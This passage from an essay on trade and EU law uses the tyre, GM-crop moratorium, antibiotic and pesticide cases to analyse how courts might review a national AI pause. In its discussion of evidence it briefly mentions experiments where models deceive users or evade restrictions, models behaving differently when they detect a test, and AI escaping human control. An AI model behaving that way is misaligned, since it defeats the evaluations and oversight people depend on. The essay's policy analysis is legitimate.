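In *Brazil – Retreaded Tyres* (WTO, 2007), the Appellate Body held that it would be difficult to find an import ban necessary unless the ban was likely to make a "material contribution" to its aim. Brazil argued that even a marginal contribution was enough because it aimed to reduce the risks from waste tyres as far as possible, but the Appellate Body disagreed. This requirement is stricter than the ordinary suitability stage, where any real contribution is enough, and it prevents a government from justifying a severe measure simply by choosing an extreme aim.

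Brazil did not have to put a number on the contribution. A government can rely on data, on projections, or on qualitative reasoning from hypotheses that are tested and supported by evidence. The panel had taken the last route, in three steps:

- Without imported retreads, Brazilians would buy new tyres, which last longer, or tyres retreaded in Brazil from local ones.
- Brazil had the capacity to retread its own tyres and was already retreading some of them, so fewer tyres would become waste.
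- Fewer waste tyres would mean fewer places for mosquitoes to breed and fewer fires.

The Appellate Body accepted this reasoning, though it said estimates of the size and timing of the reduction would have been very useful. It also recognized that some policies, such as those against climate change, take a long time to show results.

The European Communities proposed many alternatives, and all of them failed.

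| Proposed alternative | Why it failed |
|---|---|
| Encouraging retreading within Brazil | Brazil was already doing this or starting to |
| Better enforcement of the ban on used tyres | Brazil already had the ban |
| Collection and disposal schemes | Brazil already had them, and they left the risks of disposal |
| Landfill | Leaching of toxic substances, fires and mosquitoes |
| Stockpiling | Did not dispose of the tyres, and could be dangerous even when controlled |
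| Incineration | Possible toxic emissions, with the cleanest technology often too expensive |
| Recycling | High costs, small quantities and some doubts about safety |

The Appellate Body treated the first three as complements to the import ban, since they were parts of a wider strategy. That strategy also required manufacturers and importers of new tyres to dispose of five waste tyres for every four new ones. Replacing one part of it with another would have weakened the whole. Landfill, stockpiling and incineration failed as alternatives because they carried their own risks, which judges must count when comparing measures.

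The treatment of complements is the least convincing part of the ruling. Let C be the milder measures a country already has, and C* the same measures with better enforcement. An import ban M adds something if

E(C + M) > E(C).

But M is still unnecessary if C* is reasonably available, restricts trade less, and

E(C*) ≥ E(C + M).

The Appellate Body mostly dealt with the first comparison. It had told Korea to spend more on policing, yet it rejected better enforcement as an alternative to Brazil's ban because the rules were already in place. The cases differ, since Korea's ordinary policing could plausibly have replaced its separate shops, while Brazil's other measures dealt with different sources of waste. Even so, a government should not be able to protect a ban from challenge by first adopting all the milder measures and enforcing them badly.

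An AI pause would need auditors anyway, so the government could argue that audits complement the pause and cannot replace it. A developer should respond by proposing better audits, with more staff and deeper access than the government currently provides, and asking what the pause would add to them.

### The exemptions that sank the ban

Brazil's ban passed the necessity test but failed at step 5. After Uruguay challenged the ban, a tribunal of Mercosur, the South American trade bloc, ruled that the ban broke a promise not to create new trade restrictions. Brazil responded by exempting certain retreaded tyres from Mercosur countries. Some Brazilian retreaders had also obtained court injunctions that let them import used tyres. A used European tyre could therefore enter Brazil to be retreaded there, but not if a European company had already retreaded it.

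The panel had looked at import quantities, and found the Mercosur imports too small to matter so far but the imports under court orders large enough to undermine the ban significantly. The Appellate Body looked mainly at the reasons for the discrimination. It reasoned that complying with a tribunal or a court is rational but has nothing to do with reducing the risks from waste tyres, and that these exemptions worked against that aim. It therefore found both exemptions unjustifiable.

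*The Brazilian Tyres Case* (Lavranos, 2009) criticizes the Appellate Body for showing so little deference to the Mercosur tribunal. But Brazil was partly responsible for its awkward position, because it could have raised a health defence in the Mercosur case and did not. And if exemptions were acceptable whenever another treaty required them, governments could excuse discrimination by signing more treaties.

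An AI pause could run into similar trouble if it exempted a frontier developer because a trade agreement protects it, since that reason is unrelated to safety. Exempting companies well behind the frontier does have a safety reason, because their models are probably less dangerous. EU law addresses exemptions unrelated to a measure's aim through its consistency requirement.

### Are audits like controlled use?

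Audits share the main weakness of controlled use, since both depend on many people behaving well. Engineers have to keep accurate records, managers have to pass on bad results, auditors have to notice what is missing, and officials have to act on what they learn. A court that followed the asbestos ruling closely might conclude that audits cannot deliver a high level of protection.

The case against controlled use of asbestos was strongest for building sites and home repairs, where huge numbers of people handle it with little supervision. Only a few companies train frontier models, so inspectors can at least find the people they need to watch, as they can in factories. The comparison with home repairs fits better once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers needed to run or modify it), because users can then remove safeguards at home. The asbestos reasoning is therefore probably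 a stronger argument against relying on safeguards in openly released models than against relying on audits of training.

An AI pause, like rules for handling asbestos, depends on people complying. Inspectors can identify asbestos in a shipment far more easily than they can tell capabilities research from safety research. The Appellate Body could compare an asbestos ban that would plainly reduce exposure with handling rules that many people might ignore, but both an AI pause and audits could fail because people evade them.

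### When the size of the risk is disputed

Asbestos and AI differ more in the evidence of harm. International bodies had recognized chrysotile as a carcinogen since 1977, and all four experts consulted by the asbestos panel agreed that it endangered health. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2022) cites an estimate by two UN agencies that exposure to asbestos at work caused 209,481 deaths in 2016. Nobody has comparable figures for catastrophic AI risk, and the AI Futures Project is far more worried about it than Amodei is.

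Some of the Appellate Body's reasoning still helps a government when experts disagree about the size of a danger. A country does not have to put a number on a risk, and it may rely in good faith on a minority scientific opinion from qualified and respected sources. These principles were easy to apply in the asbestos case because the experts agreed on the basic facts. Judges might well ask for more evidence when experts disagree about whether the danger exists at all. Food and plant health measures also fall under a separate WTO agreement, which governed the dispute over genetically modified crops and has stricter evidence requirements.

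The right to choose a level of protection also applies to AI, but it is much harder to apply there. France could aim to halt the spread of a known hazard, asbestos, and judges could see that controlled use would let some exposure continue. If a government says it will tolerate a catastrophic AI risk of 2 in 1,000 a year, nobody can measure whether any policy achieves this.

Suppose again that the risk without any new law is 10 in 1,000. In this invented example, estimates of the risk under audits range from 1 to 6 in 1,000. Estimates under a pause range from 1 to 8 in 1,000, because nobody knows how much development would move abroad. Audits might leave three times the tolerable risk, and on the asbestos reasoning that doubt could be enough to reject them. But the pause might leave four times the tolerable risk, so it would be odd to reject audits as unproven and then accept a pause that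 is at least as unproven.

The Appellate Body did not have to solve this problem with asbestos, but the material contribution test offers a partial answer. Before anyone discusses alternatives, the government has to show that its own measure is likely to achieve something substantial. For a national pause, it would need to support at least three hypotheses:

- Domestic developers would actually stop making frontier models more capable.
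- Foreign developers would not quickly replace the work that had stopped.
- People would use the extra time in ways that reduced the risk.

A government could support the first with a credible plan for monitoring chips. The second is plausible for a short American pause, but much less plausible once Chinese companies have had time to catch up. The risks of whatever replaces the banned activity also count, as they did with the substitute fibres. A foreign model built with fewer precautions might be more dangerous than the one it replaces.

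The third hypothesis is the hardest to support. If the government plans to negotiate an international agreement during the pause, the plan's success depends on talks whose outcome is uncertain. The Appellate Body refused to treat consultations as an alternative in the gambling case for the same reason. That ruling concerned alternatives to a measure, so it would not automatically defeat a pause. But a court that applied it to alternatives proposed by developers could fairly ask the government for something firmer than a hope of agreement, such as a funded programme of safety research.

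## The European moratorium on genetically modified crops before the WTO

France and Brazil announced their bans, so trade judges could compare each ban with milder measures. The European Communities (the EU's name at the WTO until 2009), by contrast, stopped approving new genetically modified (GM) products for about four years and denied doing so. This moratorium is probably the closest thing in trade law to a pause on a new technology, but the panel ruled on delay and said very little about necessity.

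### A moratorium that nobody adopted

European law required companies to get approval before growing or selling a GM crop. If governments disagreed about an application, a committee of their representatives voted on it. Approval required 62 of the 87 votes, and the committee had not approved a GM plant since March 1998, as BioWorld reported.

In June 1999, five governments made the stoppage deliberate. The *Statement by the Danish, Greek, French, Italian and Luxembourg delegations* (1999) called for tighter risk assessment, monitoring and labelling, and for steps to restore public confidence. According to edie's *EU environment ministers freeze GMO authorisations*, the five would use their powers to prevent new authorizations until the EU had laws on labelling and tracing GM products. They held 30 votes, so a product they opposed could get at most 57, five short of the number needed for approval.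 The five could therefore stop approvals without anyone passing a law or announcing a decision.

The politicians involved knew that this was legally awkward. Germany's environment minister, Jürgen Trittin, called it "a de facto moratorium, though legally-speaking we cannot call it that", quoted in Down To Earth's *Moratorium on GMOS* (1999). The European Commission replied to the five that it had a clear legal obligation to keep processing applications, BioWorld reported, but no approvals followed.

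The United States and Canada began a WTO complaint on 13 May 2003, and Argentina joined them a day later. Dorn (2007) writes in *The Regulation of Genetically Modified Organisms* that the United States had held back for fear of a consumer backlash, and acted once countries such as Zimbabwe and China began to copy the European approach. The complainants challenged the general moratorium, the delays to particular products, and the bans that some member states had placed on crops the EU had already approved. They did not dispute Europe's right to require approval.

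### What the panel found

The complaint relied mainly on the SPS Agreement, which covers measures to protect human, animal and plant health against risks such as pests, diseases and contaminated food. The panel issued its report in September 2006. Nobody appealed, and WTO members adopted it that November.

| Challenged measure | Finding | Provisions breached |
|---|---|---|
| General moratorium, June 1999 to August 2003 | It existed and caused undue delay | Annex C(1)(a), first clause, and Article 8 |
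| Delays to 27 particular products | Undue delay for 24 of them | Annex C(1)(a), first clause, and Article 8 |
| Safeguard bans in six member states | None was based on a risk assessment | Article 5.1 and, by implication, Article 2.2 |

These findings come from the WTO's official summary (2006). Annex C(1)(a) requires governments to carry out approval procedures "without undue delay", and Article 8 makes the annex binding. Article 5.1 requires them to base health measures on a risk assessment, and Article 2.2 forbids them to keep a measure without sufficient scientific evidence. The six states (Austria, France, Germany, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg) had nine bans between them, according to Global Farmer Network's *Decision on EU biotech strengthens WTO rules based system*.

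Europe's main defence was that no moratorium existed, because no official document had declared one, but the panel looked at what had happened in practice. *EC – Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*, the WTO's one-page summary of the case, explains that the panel called the moratorium general because it applied to every pending application, and de facto because nobody had formally adopted it. A regulator that stopped issuing licences for frontier models would be unlikely to escape review just because it had not announced a pause.

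Europe only had to finish its approval procedures, which could still end in refusal, and the panel did not decide whether GM crops are safe. Lim and Lim (2006), writing for the Third World Network, an advocacy group, point out in *Summary of the conclusions and recommendations* that the ruling does not make every moratorium on GM crops illegal. This is right, though it leaves open what a legal moratorium would look like.

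### The necessity claim that went nowhere

The SPS Agreement has its own necessity rule. Under Article 5.6, a health measure must not restrict trade more than is required to reach the country's chosen level of protection, taking technical and economic feasibility into account. A footnote explains what a complainant has to show. Let L be the chosen level of protection. A measure M breaches the rule if there is a reasonably available alternative A such that

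E(A) ≥ L and B(A) is significantly lower than B(M),

where B counts only the restriction on trade. As in the other WTO cases, A only has to reach L, but here a slightly milder alternative is not enough.

Canada argued that the moratorium broke Article 5.6, and Canada and Argentina said the same of the delays to particular products. The panel rejected all these claims because Article 5.6 applies only to sanitary or phytosanitary measures, which governments apply to protect against the risks listed in the agreement. The panel accepted that Europe's approval procedures were such measures, but it saw the moratorium as a decision about how to operate those procedures, which postponed final decisions on products without itself setting or achieving any level of protection. The rules on necessity, risk assessment and scientific evidence therefore did not apply to the moratorium.

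Canada and Argentina also invoked Article 5.6 against the national bans, but the WTO's summary lists only breaches of Articles 5.1 and 2.2 for those bans. So the panel never asked whether Europe could have reached its level of protection with a milder measure, such as approving crops on condition that growers monitored them.

*Prior Approval Systems and the Substance – Procedure Dichotomy Under the WTO SPS Agreement*, an article in the Journal of World Trade, argues that the moratorium amounted to a marketing ban on all biotech products and criticizes the panel for treating it as mere procedural delay. The criticism is strong, because a company that cannot sell its seeds for four years is in much the same position whether the government has banned them or is still deciding. The panel's approach also gives governments an incentive to stall. Had Europe openly enacted a temporary ban on health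 grounds, it would have needed a risk assessment or a case for acting provisionally, and Canada could have proposed milder alternatives. Because Europe stalled instead, it had to defend only the delay.

### Good and bad reasons for waiting

The panel understood "undue delay" as an unjustifiable loss of time. Oliva and Zarrilli (2007), in *WTO Panel Report on the "EC–Biotech" Case*, a note for the UN's trade and development body, explain that the reason for a delay mattered more than its length. A government may take the time it reasonably needs to determine, with adequate confidence, whether a product meets its health requirements. One application, for a GM potato, had been pending for more than seven years, yet the panel found that the complainants had not shown undue delay.

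The panel considered two possible justifications for the general moratorium:

- **Missing legislation.** The five governments wanted to wait for new laws on labelling and traceability. The panel replied that rules nobody had yet adopted were not European requirements, so checking products against them could not justify a delay. If Europe thought such requirements important, it could have attached them as conditions to its approvals.
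- **Changing science.** The panel allowed for a prudent and precautionary approach, but within limits, because otherwise governments could justify any delay and the duty to avoid it would mean nothing. Gaps in the science do not prevent a government from reaching a decision on an application.

Europe also argued that the precautionary principle had become a general principle of international law. The WTO panel noted that no international court had authoritatively recognized it as one, and declined to settle the question.

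Under this reasoning, a licensing office for frontier models could delay an application while its evaluators finished a test that the law required. It could not delay every application because the legislature was debating a stricter law. If nobody knew how to test for some danger, the office would have to refuse the licence, grant it with conditions, or take a provisional measure that it was prepared to defend. This seems a good rule, because a developer can challenge the reasons given for a refusal but has much less to argue against if it gets no answer.

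Attaching conditions works less well for AI, however. Officials in 1999 knew how to label maize and trace it through the food supply, and were only waiting for a law requiring it. But if Westover is right that nobody can yet make a convincing safety case for a dangerously capable model, replacing a pause with a requirement to make one would either stop development anyway or let models through on a bad argument.

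### Provisional measures and the national bans

Article 5.7 is the SPS Agreement's allowance for precaution. It lets a government act before it has a full risk assessment, on four conditions:

1. The relevant scientific evidence is insufficient.
2. The government bases the measure on the pertinent information that is available.
3. It seeks the additional information needed for a more objective assessment of the risk.
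4. It reviews the measure within a reasonable period of time.

The panel treated Article 5.7 as a right, not an exception, so the complainants had to show that the national bans did not qualify. They succeeded on the first condition, which requires that the scientific evidence be insufficient. EU scientific committees had already assessed the banned crops and reached favourable conclusions, and all parties agreed that these were proper risk assessments. The complainants argued that the evidence must therefore have been sufficient. The EU replied that evidence can be enough for one government and too little for another that wants more protection. The panel agreed with the complainants, holding that evidence is insufficient only if it does not allow an adequate risk assessment, and that a government's wish for more precision does not make an assessment invalid.

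Because Article 5.7 did not apply, the bans had to be based on a risk assessment under Article 5.1. Austria, for example, cited a laboratory study in which pollen from maize modified to produce an insecticide harmed monarch butterfly caterpillars. The panel found that such studies pointed to possible harm but did not evaluate how likely it was in the field. Governments may rely on a minority scientific opinion, but in the panel's view that opinion must be part of a risk assessment.

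By analogy, a laboratory demonstration that a model can deceive its users would not by itself be a risk assessment, because it does not show how likely serious harm is once people use the model. An evaluation that finds no dangerous capability does not estimate the chance of catastrophe either. A government defending a pause could therefore argue that nobody has yet produced an adequate assessment of catastrophic AI risk, an argument that no member state could plausibly have made about the banned crops.

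The panel's reading of "insufficient" is hard to defend in full. Scientists often discover how little they know by attempting a risk assessment, so the attempt should not always end the right to be cautious. Oliva and Zarrilli worry that one country's assessment might prevent every other country from taking provisional measures. The Appellate Body took a more flexible view in *US – Continued Suspension* (2008), a dispute about hormones in beef. It held that new evidence from a qualified and respected source can reopen the question if it casts doubt on whether the existing evidence still permits a sufficiently objective assessment. A discovery that AI models behave differently when they detect a test might well qualify, because it would undermine many earlier evaluations at once.

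### European crop rules after the ruling

The EU had already resumed approvals in May 2004, when it authorized a maize variety called Bt11. Its developer, Syngenta, then decided not to sell it in Europe. Dorn attributes this decision to weak demand and the new labelling and tracing rules. The ruling against the EU's long stoppage did not make later approvals quick. According to the WTO (2010), the EU had authorized 34 GM products between the start of the case and December 2010, but the United States complained that it had approved none since August. FeedNavigator's *EU Ombudsman reprimands Commission over GM food and feed approval delays* (2016) reported that more than 40 applications to import GM grain were pending in early 2016, when the EU Ombudsman criticized the Commission for delays.

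The national bans were even harder to remove. In June 2005 the member states voted down Commission proposals to lift bans or restrictions on eight approved products in five countries (Times Higher Education, *Council's refusal to lift national restrictions casts doubt over GMO rules*, 2005). In December 2006, three months after the panel's report, only four of the 25 governments backed a proposal to make Austria lift its bans on two types of maize.

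The EU eventually changed its law to accommodate political opposition to GM crops. Directive 2015/412 lets a member state prevent cultivation of a GM crop even after the EU has found the crop safe. The state can ask the company to exclude the state's territory from the approval. If the company refuses, the state can ban cultivation for reasons such as land use, agricultural policy or socio-economic effects. The ban must be proportionate and must not contradict the EU's environmental risk assessment. By October 2015, 17 countries and four regions had opted out of growing some or all GM crops. The opt-out covers only cultivation, so imports of approved products continue.

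Governments got their bans by dropping the claim that the crops were dangerous. This also leaves them less open to challenge under the SPS Agreement. The panel had held that a rule with both a health purpose and another purpose can count as two separate measures, and that only the health measure needs scientific support. A government that paused AI partly to prevent catastrophe and partly to protect jobs could similarly play down the catastrophic risk. But it would gain little under a test with a balancing stage, because preventing catastrophe justifies the burden of a pause much more easily than protecting jobs does.

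The EU Court of Justice held in *Fidenato* (2017) that a member state may take emergency measures against an approved GM product on safety grounds only if the product is evidently likely to pose a serious risk to health or the environment. Italy had asked the Commission in 2013 for emergency measures against MON 810, an approved GM maize, and cited new Italian studies. The Commission saw no urgency, so Italy banned the maize by decree. Prosecutors then charged Giorgio Fidenato and other farmers who had planted it. The Court held that the precautionary principle was not enough on its own to justify emergency measures, because the maize had gone through a full scientific assessment before approval.

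*Fidenato* and the WTO ruling both make caution harder to justify after an official body has assessed a product. A licence for an AI model might likewise make it harder to restrict the model later, even if the licence rested on weak evaluations, unless the law expressly lets officials suspend it on less than clear proof of danger.

In 2018 the Court of Justice held that plants made with newer gene-editing methods fall under the full GM rules, but in December 2025 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on a law that would largely reverse this. Plants whose edits could also have arisen naturally or through conventional breeding would be exempt from most GM requirements after an official check, although seed bags would still carry a label. Plants engineered to tolerate herbicides would not qualify for this exemption. Plants with more complex changes would stay under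 the GM rules, and member states could still ban their cultivation. The law would thus replace one rule for a whole technology with different rules for different products, which is possible only when regulators can tell which products are riskier.

### How far the case applies to an AI pause

The European moratorium was more like a licensing system that grants no licences than like an AI pause, which would restrict development itself. It kept new crops off the European market but did not stop companies from developing them.

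Leakage also mattered less for crops. As farmers outside Europe planted more GM crops, the global area grew about sixtyfold between 1996 and 2006, to 102 million hectares. This did little to undermine Europe's aim of protecting its own fields and consumers. An AI catastrophe could spread across borders, so a government that paused AI unilaterally could not rely on the European experience to show that its pause would be effective.

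Mexico openly restricted GM food more recently, limiting the use of GM corn in dough and tortillas, and a panel under the North American trade agreement ruled against it in December 2024. *Trade Panel Decision Against Mexico in CUSMA GM Corn Case* reports that Canada, which intervened in the case, relied on a rule much like Article 5.6 and suggested that a zero-risk level of protection was not precise enough. The case suggests that an open restriction gives opponents much more to challenge than the European moratorium did. A government that announced it would accept no catastrophic risk from AI could expect the same objection about precision.

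The SPS rules would not apply directly to an AI pause, because AI models are not pests, diseases or contaminants in food. Other WTO agreements might apply, depending on what the government restricts. The agreement on services, which governed the gambling case, is the most likely to cover models that companies offer online. It binds a country mainly in the sectors it has promised to open. If the country requires authorization to supply a service in one of those sectors, Article VI:3 obliges its officials to tell applicants the decision within a reasonable period. The panel's reasoning about undue delay would be useful there, though not binding.

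For physical products that contain AI, such as robots, the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade could apply. Its Article 2.2 bars technical regulations from restricting trade more than necessary to fulfil a legitimate objective, such as safety or national security, taking account of the risks of not fulfilling it. The agreement has no equivalent of Article 5.1, so a government would need evidence but not a formal risk assessment. Limits on importing or exporting AI chips would fall under the general rules on goods that applied to asbestos and tyres. The agreements on goods and services also have exceptions for essential security interests, which a government would very likely invoke.

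Only governments can bring WTO cases, so an American developer could not use WTO law against an American pause. A foreign government would have little reason to complain about a law that mainly held back American companies. It would be much more likely to challenge a licensing system that kept foreign models out.

Even a successful complaint might achieve little at present. In *EU Statements at the Dispute Settlement Body Meeting, 24 February 2026* (European External Action Service, 2026), the EU objected that Indonesia had blocked a final ruling by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body, which no longer functions. The United States could block a ruling against an American AI law in the same way, because it has not joined the substitute appeal system that the EU and some other WTO members use.

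## European bans on feed antibiotics and pesticides: how closely courts check uncertain risks

The WTO panel on GM crops allowed provisional bans only where there was too little evidence for an adequate risk assessment. EU law gives the EU's own institutions more discretion, letting them restrict a product as a precaution even after experts have assessed it, as long as the suspected danger has some scientific support. EU judges leave most of the choice between strict and mild measures to the institutions but require them to follow a careful procedure.

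### An antibiotic ban that went beyond the experts' advice

Livestock farmers used to mix low doses of antibiotics into feed to make animals grow faster. The worry was that bacteria on farms would become resistant and pass this resistance to bacteria that infect people. In December 1998 the Council, where the member states' ministers meet, withdrew EU authorization for four feed antibiotics, including Pfizer's virginiamycin. The ban covered half the antibiotic additives on the European market and would cost the industry an estimated €180 million a year, according to European Voice (1999). Yet the EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition had reviewed virginiamycin and seen no immediate danger to public health.

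Pfizer lost its challenge in *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (Court of First Instance, 2002). On the same day the court, now called the General Court, upheld the ban on another of the four antibiotics in *Alpharma v Council* (Court of First Instance, 2002).

Under the *Alpharma* judgment, the institutions may take precautionary measures against a risk that scientists have not fully demonstrated, if the data available at the time adequately support it, but not against a purely hypothetical risk, meaning a conjecture that nobody has scientifically verified. Nobody can prove that a feed additive carries no risk, so if a mere possibility were enough, the institutions could ban any additive. The court considered acting on hypothetical risks even less appropriate where the law already requires prior authorization, which is itself a form of precaution.

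Within those limits, the institutions choose the level of protection. They may consider how severe the harm would be, whether it would be reversible and whether it might appear late. Roughly, they choose a threshold t(s) for a harm of severity s, and may act when the evidence suggests that its probability exceeds t(s). The threshold can be very low for a catastrophe, but not zero.

The committee's opinion did not settle the virginiamycin case because experts assess the risk, but politicians decide whether to tolerate it. The Council could depart from the opinion if it gave specific reasons at least as scientifically solid as the committee's. It relied partly on a later study on live rats, which Segnana (2002) discusses in *Precautionary Principle*. Under the *Alpharma* judgment, the Council may act without consulting the committee only in exceptional circumstances and with other adequate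 guarantees of scientific objectivity.

The obvious milder option was to wait for more research. The court held that the institutions must choose between waiting and acting on what they know, based on how much risk they consider acceptable. The Court of Justice reported that a judge had already refused to suspend the ban while the cases were pending, because nobody could rule out the risk and the consequences for public health would be very serious. The court rejected all of Pfizer's claims, according to the UN Environment Programme. Anyone who proposes a milder measure in this field faces a very deferential standard of review.

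### What "manifestly inappropriate" leaves to check

That standard comes from agricultural cases such as *Fedesa*, in which drug companies and others challenged a 1988 ban on giving five hormones to livestock. They argued that the ban was impossible to enforce and would create a dangerous black market, that information and advice would be enough to calm consumers, and that the financial losses were excessive.

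The Court of Justice declined to investigate whether the hormones were safe. National authorities disagreed about the dangers, and the Council had stayed within its discretion by responding to public concern with a ban. The Court also doubted that allowing only natural hormones would prevent a black market. It accepted the Council's unchallenged claim that partial authorization would need costly controls that might not work.

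Labelling failed as an alternative largely because the ban had a second aim. The Council also wanted to remove the trade barriers and distortions of competition caused by differing national rules on hormones. Labels could not do that while some countries banned hormones and others allowed them. Adding an aim that only a uniform rule can achieve therefore eliminates many milder alternatives. An EU-wide AI pause could be defended in the same way if the legislature said that it also wanted the same rules in every member state.

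The General Court set out what judges still check in *Bayer CropScience v Commission* (General Court, 2018), a case about pesticides:

- whether the institution followed the rules of procedure
- whether it stated the facts accurately
- whether it made a manifest error or misused its powers
- whether it examined everything relevant carefully and impartially, and gave adequate reasons.

To prove a manifest error about complex facts, a challenger needs evidence that makes the institution's assessment implausible. If the challenger argues that a milder measure A would work as well as the challenged measure M, it has to show that it was implausible to think that E(A) < E(M). Showing that A probably works as well as M is not enough. In the earlier invented example, the risk estimates for audits and a pause overlapped so much that either measure could plausibly be more effective, so the EU institutions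 would probably win whichever they chose.

### Two insecticide restrictions, two outcomes

Neonicotinoids are a family of insecticides that spread through a plant's tissues, including its pollen and nectar. In 2012, after new studies suggested that low doses harmed bees, the European Commission asked the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) to reassess three of them. EFSA found high acute risks to honeybees in some crops and many gaps in the data. In May 2013 the Commission banned most uses of the three on around 100 crops, including rapeseed and maize, and all use by amateurs. In August it restricted fipronil, a BASF insecticide from another chemical family, to greenhouses and a few vegetables.

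Bayer, Syngenta and BASF sued. On 17 May 2018 the General Court (2018) upheld the neonicotinoid restrictions in full but, in *BASF Agro*, annulled most of the fipronil restrictions. It held that the Commission had breached the precautionary principle by failing to compare the consequences of acting with those of doing nothing. The annulment did not rest on a finding that fipronil was safer than the neonicotinoids.

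Bayer and Syngenta had made the same complaint, but the record in their case included a note about possible restrictions, which officials had sent to the responsible Commissioner on 21 January 2013, five days after EFSA published its conclusions. An annex summarized a study that the companies had commissioned, including its findings on how a ban would affect the economy, employment and the environment. The annex also mentioned that the European Parliament was about to discuss a study recommending a total ban, and that the Commission had no complete overview of alternative products.

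The court considered this sufficient. The duty to compare action with inaction comes from the Commission's own 2000 Communication, which does not require a formal report. Officials need to find out the likely effects and take them into account, but they do not need precise figures, which are usually impossible to get when a government acts as a precaution. An annex to an internal note may therefore have been the main difference between a lawful restriction and an unlawful one.

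BASF's victory also came late, almost five years after the Commission restricted fipronil. The ruling would not affect growers because BASF had decided not to renew fipronil's registration as a seed treatment, Agri-Pulse reported in *European court backs neonicotinoid restrictions*. The Commission extended the neonicotinoid ban to all field crops in 2018. Bayer's appeal failed in *Bayer CropScience and Bayer v Commission* (Court of Justice, 2021). A frontier AI developer that won after five years would have been bound by the unlawful rule for several generations of models, unless a judge suspended it sooner.

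### The milder options in the Bayer case

The companies and their supporters argued for several lighter restrictions, and the General Court rejected them all.

| Milder option | Court's answer |
|---|---|
| Wait until the companies could fill the gaps in the data | This would take at least one or two years, which was too long given the risks already found |
| Leave crop spraying alone until EFSA had assessed it | The Commission could reasonably assume similar risks, because spray falls on the soil and roots can take it up |
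| Allow thiamethoxam, Syngenta's product, where EFSA had found no risk from pollen or nectar | Bees may drink contaminated droplets that young plants exude |
| Allow amateur use | The Commission may consider that some users ignore instructions and that nobody can check them |

The judges looked at the science more closely than the words "manifestly inappropriate" suggest. On spraying, for example, they considered whether the insecticides could also move from the leaves into pollen. The Commission had relied on a single study of a related but less toxic chemical. Bayer answered with an unpublished review by two of its own employees. The court thought neither side had proved its point, but upheld the ban on spraying because of the route through the soil.

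The companies also warned that farmers would switch to older pesticides that might be worse for bees. The court agreed that some would switch, but the companies' study did not examine the effect on bees. Four member states had suspended some uses for several years without reporting environmental harm, and the court let the Commission rely on the lack of reports without investigating. Under this approach, a developer who argued that an AI pause would move development to less careful foreign companies would have to provide evidence. The WTO's material contribution test would put more of that burden on the government.

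EU pesticide law can set an even stricter test for milder measures when a company first seeks approval for a product. The *Bayer* judgment cites a 2007 ruling, in a case brought by Sweden, that authorities could approve a substance with restrictions on its use only if they established beyond reasonable doubt that those restrictions would make it safe. If an AI licensing law adopted this rule, officials could rarely approve a dangerous model on the basis of deployment restrictions, because nobody could prove that the restrictions would work. Officials who doubted the milder measure would then be required, not just permitted, to impose the stricter one. But the court was interpreting a particular pesticide directive, so the rule would not automatically apply to AI.

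The neonicotinoids' earlier approval gave them little protection. When the Commission reviews an approved pesticide, it has to show that the product no longer meets the conditions for approval, but solid evidence that reasonably raises doubts is enough. The legislature had also tightened the conditions since then, to require that honeybees have negligible exposure or that their colonies suffer no unacceptable effects. The Commission could therefore point to risks that the original studies had been unable to detect. Italy had a much harder task in *Fidenato*, because it was taking emergency measures on its own against a product that the EU had approved.

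### How an EU court might review an AI pause

A pause would first have to meet the evidence threshold. If the only support were a theoretical argument that superintelligent AI would escape human control, a court might treat it as conjecture. Experiments in which existing models deceive their users or evade restrictions would make the danger less hypothetical, even if they don't amount to a risk assessment. The institutions could accept weaker evidence of the probability of an AI catastrophe than they would for harm to bees, because the catastrophe might be far worse and irreversible.

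In one of the bee studies, researchers put radio tags on honeybees and found that many of those exposed to thiamethoxam failed to return to the hive. EFSA thought the doses in such studies were probably higher than most bees would take in from crops over the same period. The court accepted that the studies justified a review, since a fairly small doubt is enough to start one. The restrictions came only after EFSA had made its own assessment. Laboratory results could likewise justify an official review of frontier models, but a pause would be much easier to defend after an independent body had assessed the risk.

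At the necessity stage, the court would probably care more about whether the EU institutions had examined audits, licences and deployment restrictions than about whether they had been right to reject them. The *BASF Agro* ruling supports this only in part, because the Commission's mistake there was failing to compare its restrictions with doing nothing, not with something milder. The *Bayer* judgment supports it more directly. The companies alleged that the Commission had decided too early, and the court checked whether the Commission had remained open to less restrictive measures. The allegation failed partly because the Commissioner had said publicly, before the Commission drafted the restrictions, that a total ban would not be justified.

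Officials preparing a pause should therefore record, before they decide, what each lighter measure might achieve, what the pause would cost and what might happen without it. They could do this quickly. The court accepted that 35 days, including the year-end holidays, was enough time for Bayer to consider EFSA's findings. When Bayer submitted a further 1,000-page study on the last day, the Commission was allowed to have its own staff examine it instead of sending it back to EFSA. Similarly, developers could not expect to delay a pause by submitting their evaluations at the last moment.

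A file like this would matter less for a pause in one member state's law, which EU judges would review more strictly.

### Whether this protects rights

Bayer and Syngenta also relied on their rights to property and to conduct a business, and lost. Critics can fairly say that a right to the least onerous measure gives little protection if judges intervene only when the government's choice is plainly unreasonable. In *Fedesa*, the Court did not examine the evidence of safety because national authorities disagreed. Experts will probably disagree about catastrophic AI risk for years, so a developer could hardly ever win on substance. A procedural duty is also fairly easy to satisfy, since officials can write a balanced memo about audits even after they have decided on a pause.

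The usual reply is that judges cannot settle contested science, such as whether evaluations would catch a dangerous model. If a court wrongly struck down a pause, the mistake might also be irreversible. The Court of First Instance acknowledged that precautionary measures based on incomplete evidence can seriously harm people. It concluded that procedural guarantees are even more important in such cases, but not that judges should reassess the facts themselves.

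Deference can also protect a government that does too little about a risk. *Judicial Review of Compliance with the Precautionary Principle from Paraquat to Blaise* (Leonelli, 2020) treats precaution as a limit on EU institutions' discretion. On that view, a court might also have to ask whether a regulator had been too lenient, for example by licensing an AI model on the basis of weak evaluations.

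The reply is convincing about the probability of a catastrophe, but much less convincing about the design of a pause. A judge can ask why a pause also stops safety research, or why it covers companies far behind the frontier, without having a view on AI takeover. These questions are no harder than the ones in the *Bayer* case, where the judges followed a long argument about how plants absorb insecticide and when bees look for water.

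A bigger problem is that procedural review works best when an independent body has done the science. EFSA could identify gaps in the data on neonicotinoids and which uses were dangerous. Unless AI has a body of similar standing with access to the models, the Commission might have to rely mostly on developers' own evaluations and outsiders' guesses, and a careful procedure could do little to improve that evidence.

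## German school closures in 2021: testing as an alternative to closing

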